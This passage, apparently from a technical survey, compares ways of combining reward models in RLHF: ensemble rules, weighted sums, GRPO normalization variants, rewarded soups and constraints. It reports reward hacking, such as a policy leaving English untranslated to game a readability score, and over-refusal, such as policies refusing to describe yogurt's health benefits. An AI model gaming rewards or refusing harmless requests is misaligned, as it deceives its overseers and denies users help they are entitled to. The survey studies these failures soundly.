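A second check can remove this distortion if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check and of the judges. The developer calculates the ensemble's error against each check separately and takes the covariance of the two results, so mistakes made by only one check average out. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single check with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such checks gave 0.623.

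Independent checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, because two related language models may miss the same errors. They compared two reward models from different families as possible checks. The correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank replies in opposite orders.

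The estimate that four judges count as 1.5 has the same weakness, since it uses one held-out reward model to measure quality. Independent mistakes by that model would make the estimate too low, while mistakes it shares with the judges would make it too high.

Getting enough data is a further obstacle. The team also derived a statistical guarantee from the two-check method and tested it on 80 maths problems. The guarantee held in all 855 combinations of judges, rules and numbers of candidates, but it was useless because it allowed the largest error possible on the scale. The team estimates that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of replies.

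### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

Running five reward models on every reply takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have looked for substitutes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one model with three output layers that each give a score. In PPO training, it reduced reward hacking compared with an ordinary reward model. But because the three outputs share the rest of the network, they can also share its errors.

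*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains several specialized parts within one reward model, then averages their weights to get a model of ordinary size. The paper compares this model with ensembles of four reward models combined by each of the three standard rules. In PPO training, the versions trained with four or six active parts generally achieved higher gold scores than the ensembles, though the scores still peaked and then fell.

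On one test of helpfulness, the three ensemble rules picked the reply that people preferred 54.6% to 55.0% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the best merged model and 44.6% for a single ordinary model. The single model did worse than guessing, so these were weak reward models. The three rules performed almost equally, as in the other studies.

Using different model families gives no guarantee either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged solutions to maths problems. One was the model in training, and the others were fixed models, one from each of three other families. The reward was the judges' average log probability for the answer "Yes". This is more cautious than averaging the probabilities, because one judge that is nearly certain of "No" lowers the reward sharply. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the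 reward kept rising.

Other methods use disagreement between the reward models to limit how far the policy moves. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each reply by the variance of its reward. A variance penalty on the reward pushes the policy away from a reply the reward models disagree on, whereas this method keeps the reply's probability close to its original value, whether its average score is high or low.

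In a simulation with three possible replies, where the worst one had the least reliable score, ordinary training produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method. The underlying theory assumes that the reward errors are independent and average to zero, so it does not cover cases where every reward model overrates the same habit.

The minimum can also work without reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model first. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each. For every possible response, they take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction for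 each prompt, and rescale the results to sum to one. A response that only one policy favours therefore stays unlikely.

The paper proves that, with finite sets of prompts and responses, this method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. In the paper's tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the method consistently did better than DPO. Generating a response takes longer when the policies disagree, because the sampling procedure rejects more attempts. Using separate data for each policy makes their random errors more independent, but a preference that most annotators share, such as one for long answers, would appear in every part of the data.

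### One formula for all three rules

The three rules look unrelated, but Hahami and colleagues derive them from one formula. They imagine an adversary who changes the weights of the ensemble's scores to make the average as low as possible. The adversary pays a charge of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original, equal ones. The lowest total of average and charge is

−β · log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

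For the reply with scores 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and β = 5, the adversary cuts the weight of the 6 from 20% to about 7%. The average drops from 1.2 to 0.42, the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.33, and the reply's effective reward is 0.75. A larger β penalizes changes to the weights more heavily and brings the result closer to the mean, while a smaller β brings it closer to the minimum.

| β | Honest | Fools one model | Excellent, but one model misreads it |
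|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean) | 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Close to 0 (minimum) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula, and is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. When the scores are lopsided and β is small, the penalty can be far too large. At β = 1, the reply that fools one model gets a combined score of −1.68, although no model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues note that no reweighting of the models' scores could produce such a value.

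Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL coefficient from the policy's training as the adversary's β, so that developers don't have to tune λ. In the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues, where a KL coefficient of 0.01 worked well, this would make λ equal to 50, whereas 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients have different purposes and need not be equal, so developers still have to choose a value for λ.

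The variance estimate is also uncertain in a small ensemble. With five members and normally distributed scores, its typical error is about 71% of the true variance, so a penalty based on it will often be much too large or too small for a particular reply.

### Protection against errors outside the ensemble

All three rules consider only the rewards that the ensemble's members give. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. With both rewards scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the starting policy, the policy maximizes

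r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from that of the starting policy. If the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy, it improves by at least this amount. The guarantee covers errors that every member of an ensemble might share.

The guarantee is very conservative. Suppose a policy produces only the better half of the starting model's responses, as ranked by a normally distributed proxy. Then P is about 0.8 and χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.46. With a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives −0.23, so the policy might be worse than the starting model. Yet with the same correlation, if the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the true reward would rise by 0.32.

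There is also no established way to choose r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, r = 0.4 in their language-model experiment. The proxy reward in that experiment came from a 70-million-parameter model and the true reward from an 8-billion-parameter model. An ensemble raised the true reward only slightly over the starting policy and had a lower worst-case reward than their method. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it trains the policy for that same worst case.

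### When to use each rule

The mean is a good default when the reward models are fairly accurate, their errors are mostly independent and the policy stays close to its starting point. It uses every score, has no λ to set and is unaffected by the constants that models add for each prompt. The more cautious rules had no clear advantage over it in the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Afrin and Shihab.

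The minimum is better when a false reply would do much more harm than the loss of an excellent one, and when the developer has no reliable data for choosing λ. It needs scores on a common scale, and it becomes harsher as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 below the true quality, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below it. Replies that are hard to judge lose the most, even when they are good. (Taking the minimum over rewards for different qualities raises separate problems, which a later section covers.)

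When one low score shouldn't be enough to reject a reply, a variance penalty suits noisy reward models under strong optimization, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. To set λ, the developer needs replies of known quality, which should resemble those the trained policy will produce. If people rate the top choices of all three rules as poor, adjusting λ is unlikely to help. The budget would then be better spent on an exact answer checker or reward models with separate pretraining than on more copies of the same model.

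## Adding up different rewards, and training policies across the weights

When rewards measure different qualities, a reply's high and low scores may all be accurate, so the developer has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. The usual way to express this decision is a weighted sum,

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K,

which the policy learns to maximize. This training never tests for dominance, so Pareto selection is not literally at work, but Pareto optimality helps to describe which policies a sum can produce.

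### Which candidates a sum can choose

If all the weights are positive, the candidate with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. Any candidate that dominated it would score at least as well on every reward and better on at least one, so it would have a higher weighted sum.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the theorem for minimization and adds that if any weight is zero, an optimum of the weighted sum is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal. For example, if only brevity has a nonzero weight, the bare guess R and its misspelt copy tie for the best score, although R dominates the copy.

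The rambling solution S can therefore never win with positive weights. But R can, because nothing dominates it.

The converse of the theorem is false, since some Pareto-optimal candidates don't win with any weights. On a graph with one reward on each axis and a point for each candidate, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The winner is the last point the line touches as it slides away from the origin. If the front bulges outward, the winner can be anywhere along the curve and moves gradually as the slope changes. If the front sags towards the origin, the line passes the middle of the curve first, so the winner is always at one of the ends.

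| Weight on the first reward (the second gets the rest) | Winner on an outward front, where the squares of the scores add up to 1 | Winner on an inward front, where their square roots add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | (0.69, 0.72) | (0, 1) |
| 0.51 | (0.72, 0.69) | (1, 0) |

On the inward-curving front, a tiny change in the weights can switch the optimum from one extreme specialist to the other. The midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), is never the optimum, because its weighted sum is 0.25 for any weights, while at least one of the two ends always scores 0.5 or more.

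Pareto-optimal points that no weights can reach are usually called unsupported (*ParetoChat*, 2026). The standard reference on them is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), which also shows that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points. *SURF* (2026) addresses the uneven spacing by adjusting the weights so that the points cover the front evenly. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for finding prompts that are both accurate and short, avoids the problem of unreachable points by using NSGA-II instead of a sum.

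It is less clear how much unsupported points matter when training a policy. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that they matter a great deal, because the relation between a model's parameters and its rewards is far from convex. Its method changes the reward weights during training to reach these points. But a policy can mix different responses, and its score is their average. A policy that gives a (1, 0) answer half the time and a (0, 1) answer the other half averages (0.5, 0.5). It scores higher on both rewards than a policy that always gives a (0.45, 0.45) answer.

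If policies can be mixed freely, the achievable average rewards form a convex set, so their Pareto front never curves inward. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point this out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* but call it an idealization for a single model. Even where it holds, the result may be unwelcome, because a policy that answers half of all risky questions in full and refuses the rest may have good averages without ever giving a careful answer.

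The KL penalty also makes the policy shift more gradually from one extreme to the other as the weights change. Suppose the two specialist answers and the compromise start out equally likely, and both weights are 0.5. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy still gives the compromise 23% of the time. With β at 0.01, that falls to 0.3%.

### The weights depend on the scale

Suppose correctness and clarity each have weight 1 and brevity has weight w. The totals are 1.7 + 0.4w for P, 1.5 + 0.7w for Q and 0.4 + w for R.

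| Weight on brevity | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | P, the full solution |
| 0.67 to 3.67 | Q, the compact solution |
| Above 3.67 | R, the bare guess |

With equal weights, Q has the highest total. Few developers would deliberately count brevity four times as much as correctness, but they can easily do it by accident. If the brevity grader uses a scale from 0 to 10 and the others use 0 to 1, a plain sum gives R 10.4 points, Q 8.5 and P 5.7.

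A reward with no upper limit can dominate the total in the same way, even if its scale looks sensible at first. Suppose a developer gives 0.01 points per token to encourage thorough answers. The correct 205-token solution to the remainder problem earns 1 point for correctness and 2.05 for length, while a wrong 2,000-token answer earns 20. If the other rewards can lose at most L points in total, a reward with weight w outweighs any such loss once it has risen by more than L/w. A smaller weight delays this but doesn't prevent it. Learned rewards can be unbounded too. For example, Lee and colleagues reward humour with a classifier's raw output, which has no maximum.

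### GRPO follows the reward that varies most

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the spread of each reward matters. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with many responses per prompt, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward. If the rewards conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33. Training then tends to lower it, even though the developer added it to the sum to raise it.

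MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately before adding:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (reward k of response i − group mean of reward k) / group standard deviation of reward k.

Each of the two uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, and each of the two conflicting ones has a correlation of 0.5. Changing a reward's units no longer changes the advantages. When brevity runs from 0 to 10, ordinary GRPO gives R the largest advantage of the four replies, +1.34, while MO-GRPO gives R −1.83 and Q +1.46 on either scale.

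This equalizes the rewards' spread regardless of their importance. If four replies differed in clarity by only 0.01, that difference would count as much as the gap between a right and a wrong answer.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem with 50 options and three noisy rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The experiment shows that one noisy reward can slow or prevent improvement on the others. It doesn't show how MO-GRPO handles a real trade-off, because the same options were best on all three rewards.

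In the more revealing translation experiments, small language models learned to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared their translations with those from the starting model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the starting model |
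|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability formula gives English text a nearly perfect score, and the GRPO model learned to exploit this. In one example it reworded the English sentence instead of translating it, scoring 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. MO-GRPO's Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. The untranslated sentence has the higher plain sum, 1.56 against 1.09.

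The same thing happened with Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the starting model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language. This cut the GRPO model's share of wrong-language outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO reached with normalization. However, a developer has to find the fault in a reward before fixing it this way.

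The last test combined a reward model for following instructions, which tends to score long answers higher, with a reward for matching a reference length. With Llama, GRPO raised the first score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues think a method should stay near the starting model when two rewards conflict, but a method that had learned nothing would have scored almost the same. They also acknowledge that they had no human evaluation and tested no realistic task with more than two rewards, and that giving rewards equal influence is a poor choice when one quality matters more, such as safety over style.

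### Why an easy reward can win at almost any weight

GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same separate normalization and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. It is meant to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose GRPO compares two responses to a prompt, and each can earn two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns neither, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for earning both as for earning one.

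In the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% when trained with GRPO. A version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.

Separate normalization did not prevent an easy reward from dominating at first. In the maths experiments, models earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. GDPO later recovered more of the lost correctness.

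Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and saw little effect until the weight reached 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

GRPO's formula suggests one reason. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the correctness reward is the same throughout the group and has no effect on the advantages. Suppose two of four wrong answers are short enough to earn the length reward. With a length weight of 1, the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a weight of 0.25, the totals are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, but the advantages are the same because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 therefore has no effect on such prompts, and the policy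 learns only to be brief from them. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing each reward, so a lower weight does reduce the influence of length on these prompts.

A more reliable solution is to give the easy reward only when the response has also earned the hard one. In the experiment, a short answer got its length point only if it was correct. If every answer in a group is wrong, none is rewarded for being short.

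| 7-billion-parameter model on AIME | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, and only this combination beat the original model, but it also produced more overlong answers. On the other four maths tests, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Adjusting the weight also became more predictable, as lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

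The condition also solves the problem with the four replies. If brevity counts only when correctness is at least 0.5, R's total is 0.4 no matter how large the weight on brevity is. This works only if the correctness score is accurate. For example, the muddled derivation that the grader scored as a proof would still earn its brevity points.

*Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO on a task with an obvious degenerate specialist. Its models convert digital sheet music into short programs that play it. One reward measures how closely the program reproduces the notes, and the other is the share of 12 readability checks that the code passes. An existing converter writes out every note, so it scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0.05 for readability on the artificial test set. When the readability weight was zero, the trained model also drifted towards note-by-note code. With a weight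 of 0.5, the larger model scored 0.72 for accuracy and 0.74 for readability.

On real music, however, the converter scored 0.89 and 0.09, and the larger model scored 0.58 and 0.61. With the training weights, the converter's total is about 0.94 and the model's is about 0.89. GDPO doesn't maximize this raw total exactly, but the comparison suggests that the weights alone did not rule out the useless solution. It probably helped that the model had first learned from thousands of idiomatic programs. Without that step, reinforcement learning converged on short lists of notes that captured little of the music.

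### A family of policies

No single set of weights suits every user, so some researchers train policies for many sets and let users choose. The direct approach, multi-objective RLHF, trains a separate policy for each set of weights. This deliberately builds a Pareto front, and the policies at its ends are specialists because each trains on only one reward.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO, a version of direct preference optimization that does this with less computation. It trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred one for a particular quality, such as helpfulness. Reward models for the other qualities adjust how strongly the policy learns to favour that response. If the preferred response is much worse on the other qualities, the policy learns to favour it less or even avoid it. In theory, MODPO has the same optimal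 policies as multi-objective RLHF, and in the paper's experiments it performed as well or better with about a third of the computation.

Rewarded soups need only one training run per reward. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a specialist for each reward from the same starting model, then average the specialists' parameters. For two specialists with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the mixed policy is

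θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂,

and changing λ from 0 to 1 moves it from one specialist to the other without further training. There is no general proof that averaging the parameters of two neural networks gives a good network. It seems to work here because the specialists stay close to their shared starting point.

On two summarization tasks, the soups came close to separately trained policies. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The soups scored 0.367 on the first task and 1.176 on the second, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separate policies. Much like parents in an evolutionary search, the specialists can be useful to combine even if nobody wants to use them directly.

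Specialists aren't always Pareto-optimal, either. In an image-generation experiment that used two models of aesthetic taste as rewards, mixing in 10% or 20% of the second specialist improved the first specialist's score on both rewards, including the one it had trained on. However, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that merged specialists traded off helpfulness and harmlessness poorly.

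Lee and colleagues train a single policy with the weights given in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, shifts training towards the weights on which the policy currently performs worst. They compare it with rewarded soups and three other methods on BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky questions, using rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | How it handles different weights | Hypervolume | GPU-hours |
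|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Averages two specialists | 8.79 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | Averages two policies trained on uneven mixtures of the rewards | 9.48 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Puts target scores in the prompt | 6.60 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | Inserts the weights into the network | 7.72 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | Puts the weights in the prompt | 10.59 | 9.0 |

Training eleven separate policies took 102 GPU-hours. The Bone Soups result depends on how uneven the mixtures are, and the Pareto front collapsed at some settings, including the one the method's designers recommend.

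### Crediting a policy that refuses everything

The easiest way to be harmless is to refuse to answer. When someone asked MAESTRO's policy which animals they could hunt for fun, it listed game animals with full weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and obtaining a licence. With full weight on harmlessness, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." A policy that replies this way to everything is useless as an assistant, but it can be Pareto-optimal if no other policy matches its harmlessness score.

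Such a policy increases hypervolume, the volume of score space that a set of policies dominates. Suppose one method produces a helpful specialist with scores of 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.9 for helpfulness, a compromise with 0.6 and 0.6, and a refuser with 1.0 and 0. For each reward, Lee and colleagues place the reference point a tenth of the range below the lowest score that any compared method gets. With only these three policies, the reference point is (0.12, −0.09), and the refuser increases the hypervolume by about 10%.

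If a rival method produces a policy with a helpfulness score of −0.5, the reference point drops to −0.64 on that reward. The refuser then increases the first method's hypervolume by about 41%, even though that method's policies haven't changed.

Another common measure can penalize a method for not having a refuser. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) approximates the true front with the non-dominated policies from all the methods it compares. It then scores each method by the average distance from each of these policies to the method's nearest policy. If one method contributes a refuser, the other methods score worse for having nothing close to it.

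Both measures also depend on the rewards being accurate. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* evaluated its policies with the same models that supplied the training rewards, so errors in those models could raise both the training score and the measured front.

In a more demanding test, Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that the method had overfit to particular reward models.

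The test also exposed a fault in every method on another set of questions, HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had a high weight, the policies refused even to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them. When scored with the new models, the policies trained for harmlessness got worse on both rewards, so they were not good specialists in harmlessness either.

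Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails a cleaner test because its questions are harmful and refusing them is correct. But their hunting example comes from BeaverTails, and many people would consider a list of game animals an acceptable answer.

The fault may also make the conflict between the two qualities look worse than it is. On responses from a model trained for neither quality, the original harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked only 26% of pairs the same way, far below the 50% expected by chance. Some of that conflict must be real, since a helpful answer to a dangerous question can do harm. But a harmlessness model that scores refusals of harmless questions above answers will rank responses differently from a helpfulness model even when the two qualities don't conflict. Correcting that model might improve both qualities more than any choice of weights.

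## Minimum, constraints and gates on different rewards

Adding rewards lets a high score on one quality offset failure on another. To prevent this, a developer can use a minimum, a constraint or a gate. The minimum scores a reply by its weakest quality. With a constraint, the developer maximizes one reward while requiring others to reach set levels. A gate gives a reply no credit unless it passes a test. Unlike Pareto selection, these rules don't test for dominance, and they can reject a reply that has the best score on some quality.

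| Rule | P, full solution | Q, compact solution | R, bare guess | S, rambling solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the three scores | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of the three scores | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Most brevity with correctness at least 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | excluded | 0.30 |
| Mean of clarity and brevity, but zero if correctness is below 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 |

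Every rule in the table chooses Q and puts R last or excludes it.

### The minimum

For rewards R₁ to R_K, the minimum rule trains the policy on the lowest of them. The minimum and a plain sum both select Q, and GRPO discourages R equally under both. They differ mainly on P, the full solution, whose advantage falls from +0.82 under the sum to +0.12 under the minimum because brevity is its lowest reward.

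The sum and the minimum give different results when one reward has the wrong scale. With brevity scored from 0 to 10, R still has the highest sum, but P now has the highest minimum, because brevity is no longer the lowest score of any reply. A reward with too large a scale dominates the sum and stops affecting the minimum. The developer therefore has to put the rewards on a common scale, where a score of 0.7 is about equally acceptable for every quality. Learned reward models don't provide such a scale, because their scores contain arbitrary constants.

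The minimum can also select compromises that no weighted sum can. On the inward-curving front described earlier, the midpoint (0.25, 0.25) wins under the minimum because it scores 0.25 and each end scores zero.

With a minimum, only the lowest score gives a learning signal. P's correctness could fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing its minimum, and a mediocre reply with 0.5 on everything would score higher. Training can also stall if one reward is unattainable. For example, when a problem has no short solution and every reply scores zero for brevity, every minimum is zero, and that prompt gives GRPO no signal about correctness.

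Noise causes a similar problem. Suppose a reply deserves 0.7 on all three qualities, but the clarity grader makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half the time, that grader scores the reply too low and its score becomes the reward, so the average reward is 0.62 rather than 0.7.

### Smoother versions of the minimum

The geometric mean multiplies the K scores and takes the K-th root. A score near zero on any quality brings the result near zero, but improving any score still helps. P remains ahead of the mediocre reply, 0.66 to 0.50.

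Changing the units of a score multiplies every reply's result by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Moving the zero point can change the ranking. If the developer adds 1 to every brevity score, P overtakes Q because the relative differences in brevity shrink. The rule also requires that scores are never negative.

For learned rewards, which can be negative, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose maximizing

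Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here rᵢ^ref is the reward of a reference reply that counts as good enough on quality i. Under the standard model of human preferences, σ(rᵢ − rᵢ^ref) is the probability that people would prefer the new reply to the reference on that quality. If the judgments of a given reply are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the reply is good in every respect. The sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of that product.

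In the paper's example, one reply has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities. Another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so ordinary training favours neither. But the balanced reply has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, while the other has about a 45% chance. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed reward multiplies the balanced reply's probability relative to the other's by 1.8.

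The slope of log σ is one minus the probability, so for the unbalanced reply, a small rise in the first reward counts 55 times as much as an equal rise in the second. Raising an already very high reward adds almost nothing, which also reduces the policy's incentive to exploit a reward model's errors there.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on helpfulness and harmlessness with a small version of PaLM 2. A reply won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. They helped even when the policy had moved only slightly and there was little reward hacking, so that gain probably came from a better balance between the two qualities.

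A poor choice of reference can make results worse than ordinary training, as using zero for every prompt did in a test on helpfulness alone. For training on both qualities, the team set the helpfulness reference at the estimated 75th percentile of the starting model's helpfulness scores. Raising or lowering a reference has much the same effect as changing a weight. The evaluator in the two-quality tests was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it could have shared their errors and failed to detect them.

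### Sum, product and minimum in molecular design

The advantage of these rules over a sum can disappear as the number of rewards grows. Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez (2026), in *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics*, trained a small neural network to design molecules with specified properties. A molecule scored from 0 to 1 on each property, according to how close it came to the target. The study compared a weighted sum, a weighted product (the geometric mean) and the Chebyshev rule, a weighted relative of the minimum:

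1 − the largest value of wₖ(1 − Rₖ).

The first experiments had two objectives, a molecule's solubility in fat relative to water and how easy it would be to make. When the target range was narrow and far from what the network usually produced, training on the sum collapsed in every run. The network produced nearly identical molecules that met the solubility target but missed the target for ease of making. Such a molecule gets half the maximum reward under an equal-weight sum but almost nothing under the product. Networks trained with the product or the Chebyshev rule reached the target region. With a broad target, all three rules worked about equally well.

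Adding molecular weight as a third objective changed the result. The Chebyshev rule made almost no progress, even towards a target close to the network's usual output. On that target, the product covered the trade-offs better than the sum. On a more distant one, the sum reached a higher hypervolume, though its results varied widely between runs and included many near-copies. The product improved only late in training, because a low score on one property hid progress on the other two.

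Part of the Chebyshev rule's failure may come from its formula. With three equal weights that add up to 1, a molecule that fails completely on every objective still scores 0.67. With ten objectives, it would score 0.9. Of the four replies, the rule gives Q 0.90 and R 0.70. The minimum ranks these two in the same order but puts them much further apart. GRPO would undo this compression by dividing by the standard deviation, but the training method in the study does not.

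Adjusting the weights during training to favor whichever objective was furthest from its target also helped, preventing the sum's collapse in the two-objective case. A developer can therefore sometimes keep a sum's stronger learning signal while correcting its bias. The study computed the properties directly from each molecule's structure, so it tested how well each rule supports learning, but not how well it resists errors in a reward model.

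### The minimum of averages

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to groups of people instead of qualities. They fit one reward model per group and maximize

[ the lowest group's average reward ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy on that group's reward alone. If the groups are unknown, it estimates them by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models.

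In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with opposing tastes and also judged the results. When one group was ten times as large, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's. A policy trained with that reward model beat the starting model 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The max-min policy won 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. The minority's gain is large, although the rates are imprecise because the test had only 50 prompts.

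Using the same method for different qualities would not reliably prevent specialist replies. The earlier policy that mixes (1, 0) and (0, 1) replies equally would still beat the one that always gives a (0.45, 0.45) reply. Taking the minimum for each reply before averaging reverses the result, because the mixed policy then scores 0 and the other scores 0.45. Developers should use this order for qualities that every reply must have.

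### Constraints and their multipliers

Constrained training maximizes the average of one reward, r₀, while requiring the average of every other reward rᵢ to reach a threshold θᵢ. The usual method combines them in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r₀] + Σ λᵢ (E[rᵢ] − θᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy is trained to raise L, and after each step the algorithm updates the multipliers:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(θᵢ − E[rᵢ])),

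where η is a step size. A multiplier rises while its reward is below the threshold and falls, at lowest to zero, while the reward is above it.

When the multipliers are fixed, the thresholds only add a constant, so the policy maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the combined reward in this form. The protection against degenerate specialists therefore comes from adapting the multipliers.

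Suppose a developer wants the most brevity with an average correctness of at least 0.7. For a fixed λ, the policy maximizes brevity + λ × correctness. R scores highest when λ is below 0.43, Q when λ is between 0.43 and 3, and P when λ is above 3.

Let λ start at zero with a step size of 0.1, and suppose the policy always moves straight to the best reply. It chooses R, whose correctness is 0.6 below the threshold, so λ rises by 0.06 per step. After eight steps λ is 0.48 and the policy switches to Q. Q's correctness is 0.1 above the threshold, so λ falls by 0.01 per step until the policy switches back to R. From then on, the policy repeats a cycle of six Qs and one R. It never settles on one reply, though its average correctness is exactly 0.7.

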